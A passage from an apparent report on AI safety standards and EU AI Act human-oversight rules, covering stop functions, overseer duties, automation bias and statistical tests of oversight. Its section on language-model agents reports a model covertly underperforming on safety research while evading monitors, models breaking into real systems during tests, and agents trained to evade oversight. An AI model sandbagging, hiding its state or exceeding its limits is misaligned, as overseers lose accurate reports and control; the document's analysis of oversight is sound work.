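| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, with automated decisions | A neural network detects people and triggers the brakes |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automated decisions | A network diagnoses wear in the braking circuit |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool helps engineers write the braking software |
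| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | An AI tool helps engineers write a display of brake temperature |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A network plans routes and so affects how often the brakes must act |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A network sorts the delivery orders |

TR 5469 then sorts the technology into three classes. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods were known for Class III in 2024. TR 5469 therefore has no solution for Class III technology at levels A to C. At level D, existing methods suffice for any technology, because a failure of the AI cannot affect the safety function.

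The designers of the robot thus have a strong reason not to let the neural network control the brakes. They could let it steer, and have a simple laser scanner stop the robot whenever something comes too close. The network would then be at level C, since reckless steering would make the scanner stop the robot more often. If the scanner and brakes are reliable, the designers need to know much less about the network. However, the scanner protects only against dangers it can measure. It can detect a person in the aisle, but not that the robot is carrying the wrong medicine to a hospital ward.

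TR 5469 describes monitors that check either the inputs or the outputs of an AI component. An input monitor detects data unlike the training data, such as an aisle full of smoke. An output monitor detects commands outside known limits. Either can switch the system to a safe state when it detects a problem, but only if the system can still reach that state. A stop command sent 1.5 metres from a person would be too late, because the robot travels another 1.7 metres while the command arrives and the brakes work. If the limits are so tight that the monitor allows almost nothing, the AI component merely reproduces them and has no purpose.

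A human can act as the supervisor instead, but according to TR 5469 this sometimes fails to reduce the risk enough and can introduce new risks, as in the black-ice example. One suggestion is to give the human a simulation of the likely results of different decisions. This would help an operator who has minutes to decide, but not one who has only 3 seconds.

TR 5469 is a Technical Report and sets no requirements; the TS 22440 series is meant to supply them. Part 1 contains requirements for use with existing functional safety standards, so the series will supplement IEC 61508 and industry-specific standards. DIN's *Functional safety and AI systems* lists Part 1 as a project begun in February 2025. ISO/IEC's *Functional safety and AI systems* describes Part 2 as guidance. Part 3 consists of examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

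The car industry uses "controllability" in another sense. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, defines it as a driver's ability to avoid harm by reacting in time. Engineers rate hazards from C0 to C3 according to how likely a driver is to succeed. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that this rating cannot apply directly to cars without a driver. It proposes adding "transferability", the car's own ability to manage a hazardous event without human help. This leads to the same design as the robot example, in which the machine makes itself safe first. Because these definitions differ, a contract that requires a "controllable" vehicle should specify which standard it means. A car with excellent automatic braking and no means for anyone else to intervene would do well on transferability, but it would meet TS 8200 only if the braking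 system counted as a controller separate from the driving system.

### Language models as agents

The examples in TS 8200, published in April 2024, include vehicles, an air conditioner and a television. Many of the systems that now act with little supervision are AI agents built on language models. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as systems that plan, use external tools and carry out chains of actions with reduced human involvement. They range from agents that need a person to confirm every action to agents that need no confirmation.

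Agents can meet the condition on instructions fairly well, provided the control points lie outside the model. If a user types "stop" to an agent, the word becomes another input to the model, and whether the agent stops depends on the model's output. A stop button in the program that runs the model ends the process whatever the model produces. Some products also let users take control. In OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, users could do this by hovering over the agent's browser window, according to *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025). Nannini and colleagues likewise discuss restricting an agent's access rights from outside the generative model.

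Stopping an agent does not undo what it has done. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), on Anthropic's coding agent, notes that no local control can reverse a sent message, a published file or code pushed to a shared repository. The product therefore requires permission before the agent takes such actions, instead of only monitoring them. TS 8200 warns about these irreversible side effects, which are much more common for an agent with an email account than for a machine tool.

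Requiring approval before each action also solves the problem of speed. If an agent acts every 2 seconds and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to read the log and intervene, the agent will take 15 further actions before the reviewer can stop it, but none if it has to wait for approval. Waiting is the agent's equivalent of the robot's stopped state. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), on AI in critical infrastructure, likewise recommends transferring control to a human before execution where an error could cause major harm.

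However, if a task takes 200 actions and each approval takes 30 seconds, the reviewer spends 100 minutes on it and will probably stop reading carefully long before the end. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions is more sensible. Designers also have to choose where an agent may stop. If it stops halfway through moving customer records between databases, some records may be in both and others in neither. TS 8200 defines an atomic operation as one that is "guaranteed to be either performed or not performed". It is safer for an agent to stop between such operations.

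The condition on states is harder to meet. An agent can report that it is running, waiting or finished, and its program can log every tool it uses. That may be enough for a controller who only wants to stop the agent. But a controller who wants to correct it needs to know whether it is doing the task properly, and much of that information comes from the model itself. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that one of the company's models had underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it, and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed this. In the terms of TS 8200, the model was in a state that it did not represent to its controllers.

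It is more useful to define such an agent's states by what it can do, as the robot's design does, than by whether its controllers understand what the model is doing. Controllers are never certain of that, so the stricter definition could put the agent permanently in an unsafe state, along with almost any other deep learning system. An agent that can read files but not send or delete anything is in a fairly safe state even if nobody understands its reasoning. Limiting what an agent can do protects against harmful actions but not against bad work, because a reviewer who relies on a careless analysis can be harmed even if the agent stays within its limits.

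Limits of this kind also have to match the real environment, because an operating boundary that exists only in the specification offers no protection. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that its models had broken into real outside systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations, because a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Even an operator who stops the agent immediately has no control points on another company's server.

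Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the AI Act's essential requirements. They also warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, could produce agents that evade oversight. They consider a provider's basic task to be listing all of an agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and the people it affects. This inventory would also be a good start for applying TS 8200 to an agent, because designers can add control points only to connections they know about.

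## Guidance on human oversight

A stop button helps only if someone notices that the system should stop and has the authority to press it. Human oversight provides that person, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. In a practical guide for companies, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), explains the article using the examples of software that proposes how much social aid a family should receive and a smart insulin pump that proposes doses. An official can take a day to review a family's application, but a wrong dose of insulin can do harm much sooner.

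### What Article 14 requires of providers

Under paragraph 1, a provider must design a high-risk system, with a suitable interface, so that natural persons can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The words "natural persons" exclude the automatic braking circuit that TS 8200 would accept as a controller.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in the intended use and in misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The paragraph particularly mentions risks that remain after the provider has applied the Act's other requirements. A provider that knows its software underestimates the needs of large families should therefore correct the software first and rely on officials only for the errors it could not remove.

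Paragraph 3 requires measures proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system where this is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For the aid software, a built-in measure could be a screen that holds each payment until an official confirms the amount. A measure for the deployer could be a rule that a second official reads every refusal. The provider must identify both kinds of measure before the system goes on the market or into service. VDE adds that providers must build in constraints that the system cannot override.

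Paragraph 4 lists five capabilities that the provider must give the people who oversee the system.

| Point | What overseers must be able to do | Aid software |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and detect anomalies | The official notices that refusals have doubled in a week |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output | The official knows that a proposed amount is tempting to accept |
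| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | The official knows whether "0.8" is a probability or a ranking |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The official sets a different amount |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Someone stops the software without losing half-processed applications |

The provider must enable the things on this list only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves some room for argument. For example, the provider of a program that only recommends documents to a human reader could argue that the reader needs no elaborate stop procedure. Point (b) is also weaker than the others because it requires only awareness of automation bias, and a person can be aware of a bias and still have it.

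The Act does not define "disregard", "override" or "reverse" in point (d). On a natural reading, officials disregard the software when they decide without its proposal, override it when they replace the proposed amount, and reverse it when they undo a refusal already sent. A doctor can disregard or override a proposed insulin dose but cannot reverse it once the patient has injected it, and can then only treat the effects.

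### Two reviewers for remote biometric identification

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out wanted people on station cameras. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it.

How much a second reviewer reduces errors depends on whether the two work "separately". Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one false match in a hundred. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and agrees with it, the rate stays at one in ten. Even reviewers who work separately will tend to make the same mistakes when looking at the same blurred photograph, so the real rate is probably between one in a hundred and one in ten.

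The requirement for two reviewers does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception covers the authorities most likely to use such systems.

AESIA distinguishes biometric identification, which searches a whole population, from "recognition", which searches a limited group, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. This distinction could mislead companies, because comparing passers-by with a police watch list of 200 people is still identification under the Act, even though the list is a limited group. The Act's definition sets no minimum size for the database.

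### What deployers must do

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also ensure that the input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative, and suspend use if a risk or malfunction arises.

Ho-Dac and Martinez (2024), in *Contrôle humain de l'Intelligence Artificielle et normalisation technique*, grade the strictness of these rules by their wording. The degree of obligation is high if a rule sets a duty, medium if it makes a recommendation and low if it only opens a possibility. They find that the degree is mostly high in Articles 14 and 26, with two exceptions that both concern the deployer. The deployer must have the chance to understand certain functions of the system but has no direct duty to understand them, and it may organise its own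 resources and activities.

This freedom can make a good design ineffective. Suppose the provider of the aid software assumes that an official spends ten minutes on each family, but the authority gives each official 100 families a day, which leaves less than five minutes per family in an eight-hour day. If the instructions make ten minutes a condition of use, the authority has broken them. If the instructions require only that a competent official check each proposal, a breach is much harder to prove. A deployer's obligations therefore depend heavily on the provider's instructions.

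### The missing definition

The Act does not define human oversight. Ho-Dac and Martinez regret this and argue that oversight consists of understanding the system, monitoring it and intervening in it. The Act spreads these three elements across different provisions. For example, Article 26 deals with the deployer's competence and Article 14 with the stop function. Drawing on Article 14 and a recital, they define oversight as the effective capacity of a competent, trained and authorised person to supervise a system throughout its life cycle, interpret its outputs and give it orders, including the order to stop.

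They want the definition in the law itself, not only in a standard. The EU's Court of Justice requires the legislature to set the essential rules on a subject, meaning those that involve political choices. They argue that whether a machine may decide about people on its own is such a choice, and so is the degree of human control. A standard could then refine or tighten the duty but not weaken it. They also criticise the Act because, although transparency supports oversight and oversight supports risk management, it does not provide for these requirements to reinforce one another.

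Ho-Dac and Martinez concede that human oversight may not be a mature enough concept to define, since it takes different forms in different settings. The five capabilities in paragraph 4 also largely reduce the need for a definition, because a provider can design for them without settling what oversight means in general.

A definition would matter more in a dispute over whether oversight was real. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. They judge its effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe. An official who could correct the aid software but approves every proposal within two seconds arguably has the capacity that Ho-Dac and Martinez describe. Gaube and colleagues would call this oversight ineffective because the official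 does nothing to reduce harm. Article 14 supports both views, because paragraph 4 concerns capabilities and paragraph 2 concerns risks. Ho-Dac and Martinez hope that the harmonised standard will supply the missing definition, and the European draft has a clause on terms related to human oversight.

### ISO/IEC 42105

The scope of ISO/IEC's enquiry draft, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), covers human control and monitoring but does not mention understanding, although people must understand a system to monitor it sensibly. The guidance is for organisations of every type and covers the whole life cycle, whereas Article 14 covers oversight while a system is in use.

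David Filip, who chaired SC 42's working group on trustworthiness, summed up how the draft extends TS 8200 as "Controllability + human" in his slide presentation *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report* (2024). For the warehouse robot, TS 8200 covers whether the remote stop works and how control passes to the supervisor. Guidance on oversight also has to cover whether the supervisor is competent, attentive and authorized to use the stop.

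The group had a second, "top down" project on how organisations govern and manage oversight. It was meant to build on ISO/IEC 38507, which covers the governance of AI by an organisation's leadership. In October 2024 the group considered making the project a Technical Specification or a second part of 42105, but concluded that the proposal needed more work. 42105 therefore treats oversight from an engineering perspective. A hospital that follows it will probably need other documents to decide which manager is accountable for overseeing a diagnostic system.

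Filip also reported that the drafters were tracking regional regulatory requirements, so some overlap with Article 14 is likely. They planned to publish in March 2026 but missed that date.

Even once published, 42105 will be of limited use as proof of compliance because it is guidance. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) describes ISO/IEC drafts as intended to fulfil the Act's future requirements, but 42105 can only help a provider fulfil them. Filip's list of the group's key issues included the need for "verifiable requirements standards" that could be harmonised with regulation, and 42105 does not meet that need.

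### In the loop, on the loop and in command

An earlier SC 42 report on ethical and societal concerns, TR 24368, recommends a qualified human in the loop, for example to authorise automated decisions. The European Commission's expert group used "in the loop" and two related labels in 2019, and all three are now common in AI policy. A human in the loop takes part in every decision. A human on the loop lets the system act but monitors it and can step in. A human in command oversees the system's overall activity and decides whether, when and how to use it.

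The labels change meaning even within one document. AESIA's introduction uses "human control" to mean intervening during the system's life cycle and monitoring its operation, which is similar to the expert group's "human on the loop". In the chapter on measures, a human on the loop acts after the event and reverses decisions where necessary. A person who watches the system live and can stop it fits the first description but not the second.

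The labels also leave open what each person can do. An authority that uses the aid software might divide the powers as follows.

| Person | Change one family's amount | Reverse a decision already sent | Stop the software | End its use for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official who checks proposals | Yes | No | No | No |
| Team leader | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| IT operator | No | No | Yes | No |
| Head of the authority | No | No | By order to the IT operator | Yes |

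Having the official in the loop is labelled the closest form of oversight, but if the software starts to propose nothing for every family with a foreign surname, the official can only correct the cases one by one. The IT operator could stop the software within a minute but never sees the proposals. To satisfy points (d) and (e) of Article 14(4), the authority has to assign each of these powers to someone, and the official needs a quick way to reach the operator.

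According to Gaube and colleagues, people can intervene only if they understand when they need to act and have the power to do so. They warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. The official in the example is close to that position.

They divide oversight into layers instead of relying on the loop labels. In real-time oversight, a person corrects single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on a patient. In systemic oversight, people review many outputs together, for instance to detect that a model's performance is declining and to retrain it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. The layers are more informative than the labels because they specify what each person looks at. For example, someone reviewing a month of decisions may easily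 see discrimination by surname that no single case would reveal.

### The European draft, prEN 18229-3

The European committee JTC 21 originally planned to cover oversight, logging and transparency in a single standard, EN 18229-1. VDE still described that plan in February 2026, but by the summer oversight had its own draft, prEN 18229-3. According to CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft contains requirements as well as guidance and is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Unlike 42105, it can therefore contain clauses that a provider may fail to meet.

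The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives three categories of oversight measures: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. The categories differ in when a person looks at the system, which is easier to check than whether someone is "in the loop".

They also differ in how much staff time they take. Suppose the aid software handles 2,000 applications a day and a check takes three minutes. Checking every proposal takes 100 hours, a full day's work for more than twelve officials. If alerts pick out 4% of the proposals, the checks take only four hours, but nobody sees a wrong proposal that triggers no alert. Reviewing a random sample afterwards can find such errors, though only after some families have received the wrong amount. The authority would do best to combine alerts with sampling.

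The choice also depends on how quickly someone has to act, and the draft has a clause on the reaction timeframe. If the authority pays aid on Fridays, an official who finds an error on Monday has four days to correct it, but a nurse who receives an alert about an insulin dose may have only minutes.

Another clause covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. For example, if a doctor had to approve every change made by a pump that adjusts its dose every five minutes, each patient would require 288 approvals a day, far more than a doctor could give. Instead, the pump could have an automatic dose limit, and a doctor could review the records later.

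Article 14 contains no such exception. Its phrase "when technically feasible" applies to building measures into the system, not to whether a person can intervene in time. A provider that relies on the standard's exception would still have to show that people can oversee the system effectively, as Article 14(1) requires. The exception could become the weakest part of the standard if providers can use it when intervention is possible but expensive.

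The table matches the draft's headings with the closest parts of Article 14. The draft's own Annex ZA sets out the official correspondence.

| Clause of prEN 18229-3 | Closest part of Article 14 | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Risk scenarios and selection of measures (5.2.1, 5.2.3) | Paragraphs 2 and 3 | Closely |
| Reaction timeframe (5.2.2) | Paragraph 1, "effectively" | No express counterpart |
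| Infeasibility of real-time intervention (5.2.4) | None | No counterpart |
| Overload and conflict; review of assignments (5.2.5, 5.2.6) | Paragraph 1, "effectively" | No express counterpart |
| Retrospective review (5.3.2) | Paragraph 4(a), and "reverse" in 4(d) | Partly |
| Alert-triggered intervention (5.3.3) | Paragraph 4(a) and (e) | Partly |
| Continuous monitoring (5.3.4) | Paragraph 4(a) | Closely |
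| Measures for the deployer to implement (5.4) | Paragraph 3(b) | Closely, but with limits on residual risk |
| Automation bias (5.5) | Paragraph 4(b) | The draft adds testing |
| Interpretation of outputs (5.6) | Paragraph 4(c) | Closely |
| Disregard (5.7.2) | Paragraph 4(d) | Same word |
| Override (5.7.3) | Paragraph 4(d) | Same word |
| Reverse (5.7.4) | Paragraph 4(d) | Same word |
| Safe state transition (5.7.5) | Paragraph 4(e) | Closely |
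| Remote biometric identification (5.8) | Paragraph 5 | The draft adds technical safeguards |

The draft goes beyond Article 14 in several places. Article 14 lets a provider leave measures to the deployer but does not specify how much risk the provider may pass on with them, whereas the draft has a clause on limits to residual risk. For biometric systems, the draft covers technical means of preventing unreviewed identifications and mechanisms that keep reviewers independent. A provider could, for example, hide the first reviewer's answer until the second has decided, so that compliance with Article 14(5) would not depend only on the deployer's discipline.

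The standard has no separate intervention function for deciding not to use the system at all, the first option in point (d). That decision may fall under "disregard", but ignoring one output is different from leaving the system switched off. The standard also has no separate heading for the overseers' understanding of the system's capacities and limits, though its clauses on training material and instructions for use could cover this. Most of the deployer's duties in Article 26 are missing too, as expected in a standard mainly for providers.

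The text is a draft, and comments from national bodies can still change its clauses. DIN published it on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments in Germany until 7 October, but DIN's catalogue entry does not give the outcome of the enquiry. Providers can use the draft as a design checklist now, but following it creates no presumption that a system complies with the Act.

### How Spain advises companies in the meantime

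AESIA's guide, last revised in December 2025, comes from a pilot for a regulatory sandbox, in which companies and authorities tried out the Act's requirements together. It explains Article 14 paragraph by paragraph and recommends measures. The guide is not legally binding, and AESIA presents it as support until harmonised standards are available.

AESIA recommends a human in the loop for most high-risk uses, even when there are many decisions. It advises against reviewing decisions only after they take effect, because effects on fundamental rights can be hard to reverse. For both of its examples, it says a person should approve each proposal before it takes effect. Whatever the oversight arrangement, a company should be able to switch the system off immediately and have a continuity plan for the work the system was doing. The system should also record its proposal and the person's final decision,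 which would let an authority see how often its officials' decisions differ from the system's proposals.

AESIA suggests countering automation bias with a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs. For instance, the pump might propose an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor should notice the error, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the right dose. The provider builds this mode, and the deployer uses it for tests and training. It must work only in test environments, since a deliberate error in real use could hurt a patient.

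The guide also recommends a governance model with trained staff from several professions, and it lists 32 items of documentation for providers and deployers. Many of these items are pairs of one requirements document and one set of manuals for each of the Act's other technical articles. A small company could reasonably merge most of them.

AESIA leaves it to the deployer to decide how much autonomy the system has, while the provider supplies the technical means. This advice needs care because Article 14(3) requires the provider to identify the oversight measures in advance. If the authority switched its aid software from approval of each case to occasional review, it might be using the system in a way that the provider never assessed. Approving every case, as the guidance prefers, is also expensive at high volumes.

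Some of the guide's references are out of date. It still lists ISO/IEC 42001 as a draft, although that standard was published in 2023. It refers readers to EN 18229-1 for human oversight and does not list ISO/IEC 42105.

Several of its measures nevertheless have counterparts in prEN 18229-3. The forced error mode is one way to test for automation bias, the staff training corresponds to the clause on training material, and immediate deactivation corresponds to the safe state transition. The preference for a human in the loop has no equivalent among the draft's headings, which list retrospective review alongside the other two categories. A Spanish company that relies on retrospective review for a high-risk system could therefore meet the future standard and still have to justify that choice to its supervisory authority.

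## Testing whether human oversight works

An authority can give its officials every power that Article 14 lists and still not know whether they catch the software's mistakes. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check. An auditor can work through a checklist, or researchers can run an experiment to measure how many faults real overseers find when they use the system.

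### Checklists and experiments

A checklist turns the legal text into items that an auditor can tick. Langer and colleagues give examples: the overseer has been told about the tendency to overtrust AI, the overseer has had adequate training, and there is a stop button. The auditor can test the button by pressing it, but can usually confirm only that the training took place, not that the overseer learned from it.

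Some conditions of effective human oversight are easier to verify than others. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to reduce risk. Checklists work well for the first condition, since an assessor can find the overseer's authority in a job description and a stop button on the equipment. They are poor at detecting a lack of self-control, which includes the ability to stay attentive. A person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles may get so bored that their mind wanders, even if all the paperwork is in order.

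An experiment can directly measure how well human oversight works. Overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether the overseers notice faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override the right decisions. Researchers can also compare two screen designs or two shift lengths. But experiments require people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and reliable conclusions often require several studies. A result from a hospital may not hold in a bank, and a software update or a change of staff can make it obsolete.

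Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by adding an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. This would save money, but it could miss the worst cases, where the paperwork is complete and the checklist gives a clear pass but oversight still fails. It would be safer to require an experiment wherever an undetected error could do serious or irreversible damage.

### Automation bias and signal detection

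*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. An official using the social aid software makes an omission error by overlooking a family that the software did not flag, and a commission error by approving a recommended refusal even though the payslips on file show that the family qualifies.

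Psychologists understand automation bias mainly as a problem of attention, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025). Tiredness, workload, training, interface design and accountability for the result can all affect it. People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, of trusting an algorithm less than a human even when the algorithm is more accurate. A good test of human oversight therefore has to detect both mistakes.

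Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task. The overseer looks for signs that something is wrong and intervenes once the evidence seems strong enough. Each case has one of four outcomes.

| | Official overrides the proposal | Official accepts the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal is faulty | Hit | Miss |
| Proposal is sound | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The hit rate is the share of faulty proposals that the official overrides, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound ones. A test needs both figures, because an official who overrides everything has a hit rate of 100%. Signal detection theory combines them into a measure of how well a person tells faulty cases from sound ones:

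*sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

Here z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84.

Suppose an official reviews 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are faulty. The official catches 40 of these (80%) and wrongly overrides 190 of the 950 sound ones (20%), which gives a sensitivity of 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. The authority then warns the official about automation bias. In the next 1,000 proposals, the official catches 45 faulty ones (90%) but wrongly overrides 323 sound ones (34%). Sensitivity is practically unchanged at 1.28 + 0.41 = 1.69. The official catches 5 more faulty proposals but wrongly overrides 133 more sound ones, because the warning has made them more suspicious without making them better at recognising faults.

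To improve sensitivity, the authority has to find out why the official misses faults. According to Gaube and colleagues, the relevant information must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. For example, training will not help if the screen does not show a family's payslips.

### What studies of overseers have found

Green collected 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms and classified each by its central principle. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green then compared these principles with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies call for.

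Some of the research concerned real decisions. Police in London relied too much on live facial recognition, judging its matches correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several US jurisdictions departed from software recommendations in harmful ways, often overriding recommendations to release defendants and treating Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. But Green also cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

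Green's review shows that lawmakers rarely checked whether oversight works. It cannot show how often oversight fails, because Green did not test any overseers and the 41 documents are not a representative sample. Ten of them concern US risk assessment tools that Green included because they were controversial. The review also covers only human judgment on individual decisions, so its conclusion does not apply to someone who reviews a month of decisions for patterns.

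*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In 2023, a total of 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each made twelve choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and played a game that measured whether they repaid money. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

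The researchers assigned 460 professionals to decide alone, 474 to receive advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 to receive advice from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals who received its advice that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

| Group | Gender | Nationality |
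|---|---|---|
| No AI | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | Bias against men disappeared | Bias remained |
| Generic AI | Favoured men | Discriminated against Italians |

Despite the warning, the professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, but they followed neither very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant much higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues attribute this to algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. A discriminatory AI can evidently change the overall result even if its users often ignore it, so testing only for blind obedience would have missed the problem.

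The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the experiment that oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. This is convincing for the conditions tested, but twelve online choices cannot show how a recruiter behaves after a year with the same software. Participants also received no feedback on their choices, and some complained about this. Because the experiment measured bias across whole groups, it cannot show which professionals were good overseers. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, so the intention to reduce risk may also have been weak.

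Right answers are clearer in medicine. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised crossover study by Wang and colleagues, in which 40 clinicians looked for knee ligament ruptures on MRI scans. Each clinician worked under every condition, which removes most of the effect of differences between people. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors clinicians made with AI assistance.

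That percentage is a share of errors, not of decisions. If the clinicians made 11 errors in 100 assisted readings, 5 of them would be due to automation bias. The assistance would still have helped if they made 15 errors in 100 readings without AI. The percentage also doesn't show how many of the AI's mistakes the clinicians caught, which is the most important thing for a test of oversight to measure.

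There is still little comparative evidence. Kaya and Bogers (2026) compare the fairness of hiring decisions by people, by AI and by people with AI, and describe such evaluations as scarce despite considerable research on fair hiring algorithms. Sterz and colleagues call the results on human oversight mixed, and point out that operators identified errors in some studies. They also describe a promising design in which the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system decides alone. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. This made the joint decisions more accurate for certain tasks, but nobody reviews the cases in which the set contains only a wrong answer.

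Because these results vary so much, a provider has to test its own overseers. It cannot rely on the literature alone to show that they are effective, or assume that they are not.

### How many cases a test needs

To show, for example, that an official catches more than 80% of faulty proposals, the authority first assumes that the official catches at most 80%. If such an official would pass the test by luck no more than 5% of the time, a pass supports the claim with 95% confidence.

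If the official has the same chance of catching each fault, and one case does not affect the next, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution. For an official who catches exactly 80% of *n* faulty proposals, the probabilities are:

*P(no miss) = 0.8ⁿ*

*P(at most one miss) = 0.8ⁿ + n × 0.2 × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹*

An official who catches 80% of faulty proposals has a 5.5% chance of catching all 13 in a test, which is slightly too high. The chance of catching all 14 is 4.4%, so the authority needs 14 faulty proposals if the test allows no misses. If the test allows one miss, the chance of passing is 5.8% with 21 faulty proposals and 4.8% with 22, so the authority needs 22. An official who catches fewer than 80% is even less likely to pass.

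In normal work, most proposals are sound. If 5% are faulty, the official has to review an average of 280 proposals (14 ÷ 0.05) to encounter 14 faults, or 440 to encounter 22. A batch of 280 will contain fewer than 14 faults nearly half the time, so the authority would need just over 400 proposals to be 95% sure of having at least 14. The table uses the averages and assumes three minutes per check.

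| Misses allowed | Faulty proposals | Chance of passing with a true catch rate of 80% | Chance of passing with a true catch rate of 90% | Proposals to review | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 4.4% | 23% | 280 | 14 hours |
| 1 | 22 | 4.8% | 34% | 440 | 22 hours |
| 10 | 82 | 4.6% | 81% | 1,640 | 82 hours |

An official who catches 90% of faults would fail the smallest test, which has 14 cases, more than three times out of four, so failing it is weak evidence that an official is bad at the job. A test that an official with that catch rate would usually pass requires 82 faulty proposals and about two weeks of work.

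The authority can save time by planting faults, as in the "forced error" mode that AESIA recommends. A session with 14 planted faults among 30 proposals takes an hour and a half. However, an official who finds a fault in every second proposal will probably look more carefully than one who finds a fault in every twentieth, so the result is likely to be too favourable. Gaube and colleagues also note that people are bad at staying alert during long periods of passive monitoring, which a short session cannot test. Planting faults at the normal rate and testing over full working days would be more realistic.

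The authority also has to set the test plan in advance. If it starts with 14 faults and adds 8 more only when the official misses one, an official with a catch rate of 80% passes about 7% of the time, compared with less than 5% when the test stops at 14. Selective reporting is worse. If 20 such officials take the 14-fault test, there is a 59% chance that at least one passes by luck, and a provider could present only that result as proof that its design works.

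The kind of fault matters as much as the number. If all fourteen faulty proposals contain an obviously misplaced decimal point, the test shows only whether the official notices that error. The authority should base the faults on the risks it has identified and include some that are hard to spot. It should also count how many of the 266 sound proposals the official overrides. This takes no extra time and shows whether the official passed by rejecting everything.

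### When nobody agrees on what is faulty

All this assumes that someone knows which proposals are faulty. That is realistic when the fault is a miscalculated income, but often not when it is unfairness. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a recruitment system whose provider treats a result as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result is unfair by the provider's criterion. But the employer may consider the selection fair, and EU non-discrimination law relies more on context than on such ratios.

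The numbers are also so small that one more invitation for a woman would raise the ratio from 75% to 100%. If the overseer accepts the original selection, it is unclear whether they
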